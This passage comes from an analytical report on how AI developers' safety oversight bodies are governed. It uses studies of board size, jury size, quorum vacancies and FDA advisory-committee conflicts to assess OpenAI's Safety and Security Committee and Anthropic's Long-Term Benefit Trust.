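Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, examined 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, roughly market value divided by the book value of assets, even after he controlled for size, industry and growth opportunities. Their chief executives also faced a stronger threat of dismissal, which is more relevant here because a safety committee may have to oppose a chief executive. An earlier version of the paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that Q fell as boards grew from four members to ten, then levelled off.

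These are correlations, and the causation might run the other way if struggling companies add directors. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) uses a German law to get closer to a causal answer. Companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany need a supervisory board of at least 12, and those just above 10,000 need at least 16. Most companies on either side of the 10,000 threshold had exactly the minimum, which suggests that many of the larger ones would have preferred a smaller board.

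Between 1987 and 2016, return on assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for companies just above the threshold than for those just below it. Jenter and colleagues also compared companies before and after the law took effect in 1976 and found a drop of 1.3 to 2.0 points. The main comparison covered only 67 companies, and the before-and-after comparison included only 38 affected companies. Companies with larger boards had lower profit margins and made worse acquisitions, but the researchers found no evidence that these boards replaced chief executives less often. That finding doesn't support the idea that large boards are too timid to confront management, though the researchers warn that many of their estimates of this kind are imprecise.

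Larger boards may suit some companies better. In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found that Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, rose with board size in complex companies, which need more advice, and fell with it in simple ones. The number of outside directors accounted for the pattern. Loughran, McDonald and Yang refined this in *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), using more than 75,000 annual observations of companies from 1995 to 2022. They measured complexity by counting 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in annual reports. Larger boards were associated with lower value on average, but with higher value in companies with complicated accounting, hedging or organisation. In financially complex companies, larger boards were associated with lower value. The researchers took this as a sign that these companies needed focused monitoring more than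 advice.

An AI developer is complex by almost any standard, but its safety committee has a narrower task than its board. The committee monitors more than it advises and handles confidential material, and both favour a small group. It must also understand cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of AI models, and few people know all three well.

### Why share value is a poor guide to safety

Almost all of this research measures how well shareholders did. A safety committee has to prevent rare disasters, and a company's share price may not reflect harm to outsiders unless the company expects to pay for it. A committee that halted a profitable but dangerous release might well lower the share price, and it would then look like a bad committee in a study like Yermack's.

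Rare events are also hard to study with samples of this size. Yermack's 452 companies over eight years provide at most about 3,600 annual observations. If one company in 1,000 caused a disaster each year, the sample would contain about four disasters, too few to tell whether large or small boards were better at preventing them.

*Corporate Performance, Board Structure and its Determinants in the Banking Industry* (Adams and Mehran, 2005) found that American banks with larger boards did not have a lower Tobin's Q, a measure of market valuation, between 1959 and 1999. Less than a decade later, the government had to rescue many of the country's largest financial institutions. Brookings' *The Case for Professional Corporate Boards* notes that most of their directors were independent and that their auditors had reported no material weaknesses in 2007. It attributes the failures to boards with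 too many directors and too few experts, and recommends a small group of professionals with enough time for the job. The crisis alone can't show that board size was the problem, but decades of good market valuations had given little warning of the crisis.

Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had steadier stock returns and profits, spent less on research and development, and made fewer acquisitions. His explanation was that a larger board needs more compromise to reach agreement, so its decisions are less extreme.

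This could make a large safety committee less likely to approve a reckless release. But a halt is also an extreme decision, particularly when a company has already announced a launch date. A large committee might settle for extra monitoring or a limited release when the evidence called for a halt.

### What juries add

Juries resemble a safety committee in some ways that boards do not. They answer a yes-or-no question, their members all hear the same evidence, and nobody judges them by a share price. Researchers can also show the same trial to groups of different sizes.

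Much of this research responded to the US Supreme Court, which in the 1970s allowed juries of fewer than 12 on the condition that they performed no differently from juries of 12. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the court ruled that a criminal jury of five was unconstitutional. Justice Lewis Powell conceded that the difference between five and six was hard to justify, but wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* points out that no research had compared five jurors with six. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a committee of five is too small.

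There is much more evidence comparing juries of six and twelve. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, which summarises this and other research, reports that larger juries are more likely to include members of racial minorities, remember testimony more accurately, deliberate for longer and make fewer mistaken decisions. The claim about mistakes is harder to establish than the others because researchers seldom know whether a real defendant was guilty. *Smaller the Jury, the Greater the Unpredictability* (Saks, 1996) argued that verdicts also become less predictable as juries shrink, which fits Cheng's finding about boards.

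Part of larger juries' advantage comes from random selection. If one person in ten belongs to a minority, a random jury of six has a 47% chance of including at least one member of that minority, and a jury of twelve has a 72% chance. An AI company can choose its committee's members, so it can make sure that a committee of four includes a biosecurity specialist. But adding one expert each in cybersecurity, AI and law would fill the remaining seats.

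In an experiment by Saks, groups of six or twelve watched a videotaped trial and reached a verdict. According to Florida Tech's *Group Decision-Making*, members of the smaller groups took part more equally and found the deliberations more satisfying. This supports Lipton and Lorsch's point about giving everyone time to speak. If only four members of a twelve-person committee speak, the committee may bring little more knowledge to a decision than a committee of four.

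Larger juries also fail to reach a verdict more often. When a jury deadlocks, the court can order a new trial, but when a safety committee deadlocks, the outcome depends on the rule for what happens without a decision. If that rule lets the release go ahead, a larger committee could protect the public less even if its members judged the evidence better.

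## What happens when seats are left empty?

A vacancy can leave a safety committee unable to decide even when its remaining members agree, depending on how the rules count a quorum. If the committee cannot decide, the default rule determines what happens to the release.

### Counting seats or counting people

Under Delaware law, a full board's quorum normally depends on its total number of seats, including empty ones. A seven-seat board usually needs four directors present, but the company's bylaws can lower that to three, since the quorum can't be less than a third of the seats. A committee's quorum normally depends on how many members are currently serving, so if four of five members leave, the remaining member is a quorum. Once a quorum is present, a majority of those present usually decides.

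If the rules count every seat, including empty ones, a few departures can leave a committee unable to act. Counting only current members avoids this, but may leave the decision to one person, whom management could find easier to persuade.

Delaware law lets the remaining directors fill empty board seats even when they are too few for a quorum, unless the company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise. This makes paralysis less likely, but George Farley, the sole director in the *Applied Energetics* case, tried to recruit colleagues and found nobody willing. The members of OpenAI's SSC depend on the Foundation's board to fill empty committee seats.

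One vacancy on Anthropic's seven-seat board could determine whether the board can meet. If the board follows Delaware's usual rule, a quorum is four directors, so the four elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could meet and order a halt even if the other three stayed away. If one of those four seats were empty, the trust's remaining directors would need at least one of the chief executive, the president and the investor Yasmin Razavi to attend. Anthropic's share-sale filing describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which means seats. That description stays true during a vacancy, even though the trust's directors would then be only three of the six people who can vote.

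### When nobody can decide

A committee that cannot act blocks every release if releases need its approval, but it blocks none if they can go ahead unless it objects. American drug regulation uses both rules. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it may start testing an experimental drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

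When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cannot act, some proposals are blocked and others take effect. In February 2017 it was down to two of its five members and lost its quorum, so it could not approve major gas pipelines for six months. But a proposed electricity rate takes effect after 60 days unless the commission acts. In 2014, with one seat empty, the commissioners split two to two over the results of a New England power auction that had roughly tripled costs, so the results took effect. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that it could not review the outcome because a deadlock was not a decision.

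Vacancies can also change the decisions of a committee that is still able to vote. Suppose two members leave the five-seat committee in the earlier example, where each member independently approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones.

| Committee and rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five members, three votes decide | 16% | 1% |
| Three members, two votes decide | 22% | 3% |
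| Three members, three votes needed to release | 3% | 27% |
| Three members, three votes needed to halt | 66% | 0.1% |
| Two members, three votes needed to release | 0% | 100% |
| Two members, three votes needed to halt | 100% | 0% |

When all five members vote, one side always has at least three votes, so the default rule makes no difference. If two members leave and three votes are still required, the remaining three must all agree, or the default applies. The committee then releases 3% of dangerous models if the default is to block and 66% if the default is to release.

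The default rule also affects who wants the seats filled. If releases must wait, executives lose revenue each week the committee cannot meet, so they have a reason to press for appointments that they would not have if releases could go ahead. But an executive who faces an indefinite block will also look for a way around it, such as by asking the board to give the committee's power to one person.

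OpenAI's releases appear to wait for the SSC. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony in which Zico Kolter said that the committee had sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review" and that this had delayed models. But the contract behind the committee's approval right is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether management could release a model if the committee lacked a quorum. At Anthropic, empty trust seats would hold up only the releases whose Risk Reports need the trust's approval.

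### Public agencies without enough members

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two. The four delegated the board's powers to a panel of three, one of whom left a few days later. The other two argued that they were still a quorum of the panel, and they decided nearly 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had lacked the authority, because a panel exercising the board's powers had to keep three members.

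Parties who were still contesting those decisions in court could now have them set aside, but many others had already complied or settled. Similarly, if a safety committee ordered a halt without a quorum, the order might work if management accepted it, but a company that wanted to fight it could easily argue that the missing quorum made it invalid.

A seat that appears filled can be legally vacant if the appointment was invalid. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that President Obama had invalidly appointed three members of the labor board during a short Senate break in January 2012, so the board had again lacked a quorum without acknowledging it. It lost its quorum once more in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. The Senate confirmed two new members that December, giving the board exactly the three it needed for a quorum. One member's term ran only until August 2026,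 so the board needed another appointment by then to keep its quorum.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and other discipline, has three seats and a quorum of two. From January 2017 it had one member, Mark Robbins. He kept reading cases and writing votes that could count only if a colleague joined him. None did before he left in early 2019, and the board then had no members for three years. The agency's judges still decided cases, but a losing party could keep a case open indefinitely by asking the board for review. When the board regained a quorum in March 2022, 3,793 cases were waiting, and clearing nearly all of them took almost three years. It lost its quorum again in spring 2025, after Trump dismissed one member and another retired. A new member's confirmation that October brought it back to two members.

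The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, has five seats. Its rules normally require three members for a quorum, but if fewer than three are in office, the remaining members are enough. This allowed it to keep issuing reports while Katherine Lemos was its only member, from May 2020 to February 2022. It avoided the labor board's legal trouble, but unfinished investigations still piled up, and the agency did not clear the backlog until the end of 2023. It had three members in 2025, when the White House proposed closing it.

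The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's work is the most similar to an AI safety committee's, since it reviews secret counterterrorism programmes using information from the agencies that run them. It has five seats and a quorum of three. One seat was already empty when Trump removed the three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Without a quorum, the board could not start new projects or issue official reports, though staff could continue existing projects. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and Williams was still the only member at the end of the year. The surveillance continued because it does not need the board's approval.

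### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members and had six by the summer. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because of his investments in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. The New York Times reported that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one of the seats and could not agree on any of them.

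Of the six remaining board members, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. Sutskever and the three outsiders cast the four votes that dismissed Altman in November. On a board of nine with everyone voting, they would have needed five.

The vacancies therefore made it easier to act against the chief executive, whereas the usual worry is that empty seats make this harder. They also left only four people to defend the decision when staff and investors objected.

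### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust had all five of its trustees for only about three months. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Both seats stayed empty until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025.

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust and that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. This left two seats empty. Ben Bernanke filled one in July, but Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which again left two seats empty. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs's appointment in October filled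 one.

| Period | Trustees in office |
| --- | --- |
| September to December 2023 | 5 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 |
| After Stubbs joined in October 2026 | 4 |

The trust had only three members for more than half of its first three years. Before Stubbs's appointment, Kingston, a business ethics professor, wondered whether investors had used a supermajority vote to reduce its number of seats. Kahn counted two open seats, which suggests they had not.

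A trust's own agreement, not corporate quorum law, sets how many trustees must take part in a decision. If the agreement of a five-seat trust requires a majority of all seats, three remaining trustees can act only when all of them take part. If it requires a majority of serving trustees, two are enough. After one more resignation, Anthropic's trust could not have acted at all under the first rule, while under the second, two people would have had the power to choose most of the company's board.

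### How long the trust took to fill its board seats

The trust gained the right to elect more directors in steps tied to dates or fundraising. An early version of the arrangement allowed for a first director in 2023, but the trust didn't choose one until May 2024, when it picked Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a press report that the trust would be entitled to two of the board's five seats from July 2024 and to three from that November. The trust's second director, Reed Hastings, joined in May 2025. Its directors became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined a board that had grown to seven. By then, the trust had apparently been entitled to a majority for 17 months.

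The delay did not break Anthropic's public commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the steps toward that majority specified when the trust could appoint directors, not when it had to. Taking a few months to find a good director is also reasonable, particularly if the alternative is someone who will not stand up to management. Still, stockholders' representatives outnumbered the trust's directors for longer than the design required.

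The majority then lasted 38 days. According to loops, Kreps stepped down on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the seat was still empty on October 7. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest himself, so the vacancy favoured management during those months.

Outsiders struggled to tell which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority, but it had not said who elected Chris Liddell when it announced his appointment earlier. Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely to be counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the fourth trust appointee, while loops inferred that the fourth was Liddell. If Kingston was right, the trust's majority would have depended on an Anthropic executive.

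### OpenAI's second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI's restructuring agreements require it to appoint a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that after ten months, OpenAI had not named one.

Christiano's appointment in September met the requirement, because he is an observer on the commercial board, not a director. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to the commitments made to the attorneys general, but did not say it fulfilled this particular duty. OpenAI's reason for choosing him makes no difference under the duty as Not For Private Gain summarised it.

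The Foundation still had no chief executive when the campaign wrote its September report, and the campaign thought this was probably limiting the Foundation's ability to oversee the company. A chief executive could, for example, hire staff to help the SSC's part-time members read test results.

### Neglect or design?

A seat can stay empty because nobody gets round to filling it, because the people who must agree on a candidate cannot do so, or because someone prefers it empty. The length of a vacancy is poor evidence of its cause. Trump nominated people for seats on the Merit Systems Protection Board in 2018, but the Senate never voted on them, so the board went three years without members.

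It helps more to look at how the seat became empty and what the person who controls appointments did next. The privacy board lost its quorum because the president removed three members at once and kept the one from his own party. He must have known that this would stop the board from acting. His dismissals also caused the 2025 shortages at the labor and merit boards, but the Senate confirmed new members at both within a year. That suggests he wanted different people in charge there more than he wanted the boards idle, although workers with pending cases had to wait either way.

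A vacancy is also more likely to be deliberate if the same appointer filled other seats in the meantime. OpenAI found two directors for both of its boards in July 2026 while the nonprofit-only seat stayed empty, so it could evidently recruit. This is weak evidence that it left the seat empty on purpose, because people with the right expertise and no commercial role may be harder to find, and OpenAI did meet its deadline.

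The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, could weaken the SSC by leaving its seats empty. Whether the board has a reason to do so depends on whether releases can go ahead without the committee's approval. If they can't, an SSC that could not meet would delay OpenAI's own products, and a board that wanted fast releases would do better to appoint agreeable members than to appoint nobody.

Anthropic's management cannot weaken the trust by refusing to fill its seats, because the trustees choose their own successors. It can still influence the choice, since the trustees consult the company, and it can create a vacancy by hiring a trustee, as it did with Cuéllar about seven months after his appointment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic hired him to weaken the trust. The trustees also took months to replace Kreps, but because the delay left them without their own majority, it looks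 more like slow recruitment than interference. Records of the candidates the trustees proposed, and of how Anthropic responded, would be much better evidence than the dates alone.

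## Do conflicts of interest change how members vote?

A fully staffed committee can still let a dangerous model through if some members have personal reasons to want it released. Studies of drug regulators and company boards suggest that certain ties change how members vote, and that the usual tests of independence miss several of these ties.

### Four kinds of tie

A member may have money in the company, such as shares that would rise after a successful release. She may do business with it, for example as the head of a bank that buys its models. She may depend on its executives for her seat, if they picked her and could drop her. Or she may be a friend of the chief executive, or move in the same professional circles and want to stay welcome there.

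Tests of independence catch financial and business ties more easily than friendships because shares and contracts leave records with dollar amounts and friendships don't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the outside experts on its advisory committees by reviewing their financial disclosure forms, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Dependence on executives is also hard to test for, because nearly every director depends on them to some degree. Coles, Daniel and Naveen point out in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and that stockholders almost always elect the people on it.

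### Votes on new drugs

The FDA's advisory committees provide the best evidence on whether financial ties affect votes, because their members declare those ties and then vote on the record about specific products. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, people who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without such ties. If the consultants had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

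That meeting was unusual. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a financial tie. The researchers could analyse votes on specific products at 76 meetings. Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 of these meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any outcome.

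Oddly, they found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug, while ties to the drug's own maker had no significant effect. The second result came from only 11 meetings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers suggested that any industry tie, even to a rival, might indicate a favorable view of the industry.

A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug compared with members without ties. The ratio was 1.16 for members with ties to both the maker and its competitors, which could easily be chance, and 4.97 for those who served on advisory boards for the maker alone. The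 New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) expressed these results as the probability of a vote for the drug, which was 52% for members overall, 63% for those with a tie only to the maker, and 84% for those on its advisory boards.

Someone who works for several rival companies depends less on any one of them, and they may have hired her for her expertise. But Pham-Kanter warned in Relias Media that a doctor with one tie might add others to look like such an expert, so counting ties is not enough.

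None of these studies assigned financial ties at random. A drug company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already favour its drug, in which case the board seat did not cause the vote. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on committee members' votes. The evidence was more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably.

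The FDA's committees are also much larger than those at AI companies. A typical meeting in Lurie and colleagues' study had nine members and four voting consultants, which helps explain why the conflicted votes never changed an outcome. Suppose again that each committee member approves 30% of dangerous models and a majority decides. The table adds financial ties as strong as those Pham-Kanter found.

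| Committee | Dangerous models released |
| --- | --- |
| Five members, no ties | 16% |
| Five members, one with a tie to the company alone | 19% |
| Five members, three with a tie to the company alone | 24% |
| Five members, one with a tie as strong as an advisory board seat | 26% |
| Thirteen members, no ties | 6% |
| Thirteen members, one with a tie as strong as an advisory board seat | 9% |

One strong tie adds ten percentage points on the committee of five and three points on the committee of thirteen. The odds ratios come from votes on drugs, and nobody knows whether they would be similar for votes on AI models.

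### Friends and appointees of the chief executive

*It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) used shared background as an indirect measure of friendship between directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. It recorded whether a director shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive. By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of boards had an independent majority. The figure fell to 62% when socially tied directors were no longer counted as independent.

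At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors passed the usual tests of independence, but only five of them also had no close social ties to the chief executive. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given his son a job.

Chief executives, who earned $12.8 million on average, earned $3.3 million less when most of their directors passed both tests. Having a majority that passed only the usual test made no significant difference. Boards with a majority that passed both also tied the chief executive's job more closely to performance. Complicated companies might need both a better-paid chief executive and a friendlier board, which would produce the same pattern. But the researchers found that the extra pay was followed by worse results, which that explanation does not predict.

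Coles and colleagues measured a board's dependence on its chief executive by counting the directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. In their sample of American companies from 1996 to 2010, these directors filled 47% of seats on average. As their share grew, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation in that share weakened the link between poor performance and job loss by about two-thirds. Directors who had joined under the current chief executive were weak monitors even when they were formally independent. Independent directors who had joined earlier were stronger monitors.

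The researchers also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules to get closer to a causal answer. Companies whose boards lacked an independent majority had to create one, and many did so by appointing new directors under the sitting chief executive. This made their boards formally more independent but increased the number of directors who owed their seats to current management. The results mostly held up. One weakness is that the study counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

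Neither study measured safety, but dismissing a chief executive is similar to halting a release because both require directors to defy someone they know and may like.

### The Oracle ruling

In 2003 a Delaware judge decided that ties to a university could be enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. Stockholders of the software company Oracle had accused four of its directors of insider trading. One was the chief executive, Larry Ellison, who had sold about $894 million of shares in the weeks before Oracle announced disappointing results. Oracle gave two new directors, both Stanford professors, full authority to decide whether the company should pursue the case. The professors' lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the professors' 1,110-page report recommended dropping the case.

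Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, refused to end a lawsuit against Oracle directors on the recommendation of the two Stanford professors who had investigated the claims for the board. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of Stanford closely affiliated with that investigator. A third, Larry Ellison, had donated millions to the university and had been considering a $170 million scholarship programme there at about the time the two investigators joined the board. The investigators had agreed to give up their committee pay if the court believed it compromised them, but this did not remove the difficulty of accusing a colleague and two major donors of what could amount to a crime.

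Dallum (2009) noted that courts rarely reject such a committee's request to end a case. Strine ruled against the professors partly because they had to prove their independence, so a reasonable doubt about their impartiality was enough. OpenAI's SSC does not have to prove its independence to a court before it clears a model.

Later research suggests that Strine was right to worry about donations. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay when their companies gave to charities connected to the directors who set that pay.

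### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a tie is often the first remedy companies consider. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by asking participants to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had a better look at it. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The researchers thought disclosure made advisers feel morally freer to exaggerate and led them to expect that people would discount their advice.

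Carnegie Mellon University describes a later experiment with 97 pairs of people in which disclosure again made conflicted advisers exaggerate more. But disclosure could also improve behaviour by giving advisers who had a choice a reason to avoid the conflict. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledged that experiments disagree, and that feedback, penalties and social norms may soften the bad effects. But they argued that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

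Committee members know each other better than strangers in an experiment do, so they may learn whose advice to discount. But even if they discount a conflicted member's advice, her vote still counts as much as theirs.

### OpenAI's directors

In September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain reported that six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

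- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY. Both are OpenAI customers.

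The campaign argued that such ties could affect the directors' judgment when the mission conflicts with the company's financial interests. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement that most of the commercial board be independent. But it conceded that Altman is the only director from management, so OpenAI complies on a narrow reading.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements require a conflict-of-interest policy, but they leave most judgments about directors' independence to the commercial board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the commercial company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. When the campaign wrote its report, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy or which directors it considered independent.

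These business ties affect the SSC less than they affect the board that appoints it, because only one of the committee's five likely members, D'Angelo, is on the list. His platform, Poe, also offers models from OpenAI's competitors, so his position resembles that of Pham-Kanter's experts with several ties. The comparison is imperfect, because a platform that sells access to many models can gain from every developer's releases. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so his business with OpenAI evidently did not stop him from confronting its chief executive.

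Serving on both boards is a conflict even for directors without business ties. In a 2026 trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain saw this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not take the Foundation's safety role seriously. But Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may only have been describing who does the technical work.

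Eight of the ten directors joined after the attempt to remove Altman. That is 80% of the board by Coles and colleagues' measure, compared with an average of 47% in their sample. The measure does not account for how much say a chief executive had in each appointment, and Altman may have had little influence over the first directors to join after his dismissal.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic tried to remove the financial tie altogether with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When it announced the trust, Anthropic noted that companies often pay directors in shares, which pushes them towards stockholders' interests. The trustees could counter that pressure. Anthropic's example was making sure its leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above all else.

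The design also makes trustees less dependent on executives, who advise on new trustees but do not choose them. Because trustees serve one-year terms, they depend on each other for reappointment. Coles and colleagues' measure would be misleading here, because it would count all the directors the trustees elected as appointees of Dario Amodei, who was chief executive when they joined.

The ban on a financial stake doesn't cover a trustee's hope of a job at Anthropic like the one Cuéllar took, though nothing public suggests that this prospect affected his work on the trust. The FDA, by comparison, uses a form to ask experts about financial interests they are still negotiating.

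A rule about trustees' personal finances might also miss donations to their employers. Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Christopher Stubbs all work for institutions that raise money from donors. If Anthropic gave to one of these institutions, the trustee who works there would be in a similar position to the Stanford professors. The FDA has a similar gap. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) wrote in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency had paid less attention to committee members whose organisations take drug companies' money.

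Anthropic did not say that the directors the trustees elect, who would have to vote for a halt, also have no financial stake.

Social ties are the hardest to rule out. Amodei and Stubbs both trained as physicists, so Hwang and Kim's method would record a shared discipline, but that is very weak evidence of friendship. AI safety is such a small field that a strict version of this test would exclude most of the people who understand it.

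### Employees who own shares

Employees on a management-level safety committee can have all four ties. They may own shares, they earn their living from the company, their bosses can remove them from the committee, and their friends may have built the model under review.

When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded experts who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company. Many senior employees at leading AI companies would probably exceed both limits. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that experts who had an ownership stake only in the drug's maker had higher odds of voting for the drug than experts without ties. AI employees who own shares usually have this kind of tie, since few people hold equity in several rival laboratories.

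The companies can reasonably reply that shareholders also lose if a model causes a disaster. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, according to the trust's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The argument is strongest for harms that customers would notice or courts would punish. It is weaker for a small chance of a catastrophe, because a shareholder can lose no more than the value of her shares, however many people the model hurts. Any shares held by members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group matter more if the SSC relies on the group's summary than if it can check the group's work.

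### Experts without ties

Excluding everyone with a tie could also lower the quality of a committee's decisions. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that FDA advisers with industry ties published more research and won more government grants than those without. In their model of the votes, advisers with ties were more skilled and more favourable to drugs, and removing the ties only slightly changed the chance of a vote in favour.

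After a law largely kept experts with conflicts of interest off FDA committees, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, Cooper and Golec (2019) found in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. They also found only a weak link between members' ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. A similar rule for an AI committee could therefore make members more lenient, even if it was meant to make them stricter.

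Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept conflicts to 20% or less of attendances. AI companies have fewer people to choose from but also far fewer seats to fill.

Expertise is a better argument for some ties than for others. Past work at an AI laboratory can teach a member how developers test models. Running a bank that buys AI services may help a member oversee OpenAI's finances, but it does not help them judge whether a model could assist a bioweapons programme. Members can also understand a company's technology without owning its shares.

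### Can safety experts be captured?

Capture happens when overseers begin to serve the people they oversee, and it does not require money. For example, a safety researcher who joins a company's board gains access to confidential information and a chance to influence decisions, and she could lose both by criticising the company in public.

Critics raised concerns about conflicts of interest when Christiano joined the SSC. One, a researcher once affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such affiliations had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity. Critics also complained that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had not mentioned it publicly. Christiano later gave a detailed explanation, which at least one critic found reasonable.

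In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 15% over three years. He also said he owned no OpenAI equity. But he described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. Some readers thought he had softened his language because he was now a director, while others found the statement starker than his earlier writing.

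Keeping people like Christiano off the committee would also have a drawback, because his seat might go to someone who could not tell a sound test from a poor one and would have to trust management's account. Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays, which suggests that its members were willing to slow the company down before Christiano arrived.

But capture can develop slowly. Coles and colleagues quote the governance expert Nell Minow, who observed that the longer directors serve, the harder they find it to press a chief executive for answers. Christiano's views when he joined are therefore weak evidence of how he will vote after several years.

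## Who decides when members must step aside?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, or stepping aside from the decision. But on a committee of five, each recusal removes a fifth of the votes, and the member with the conflict often knows the most about it.

### Who makes the decision

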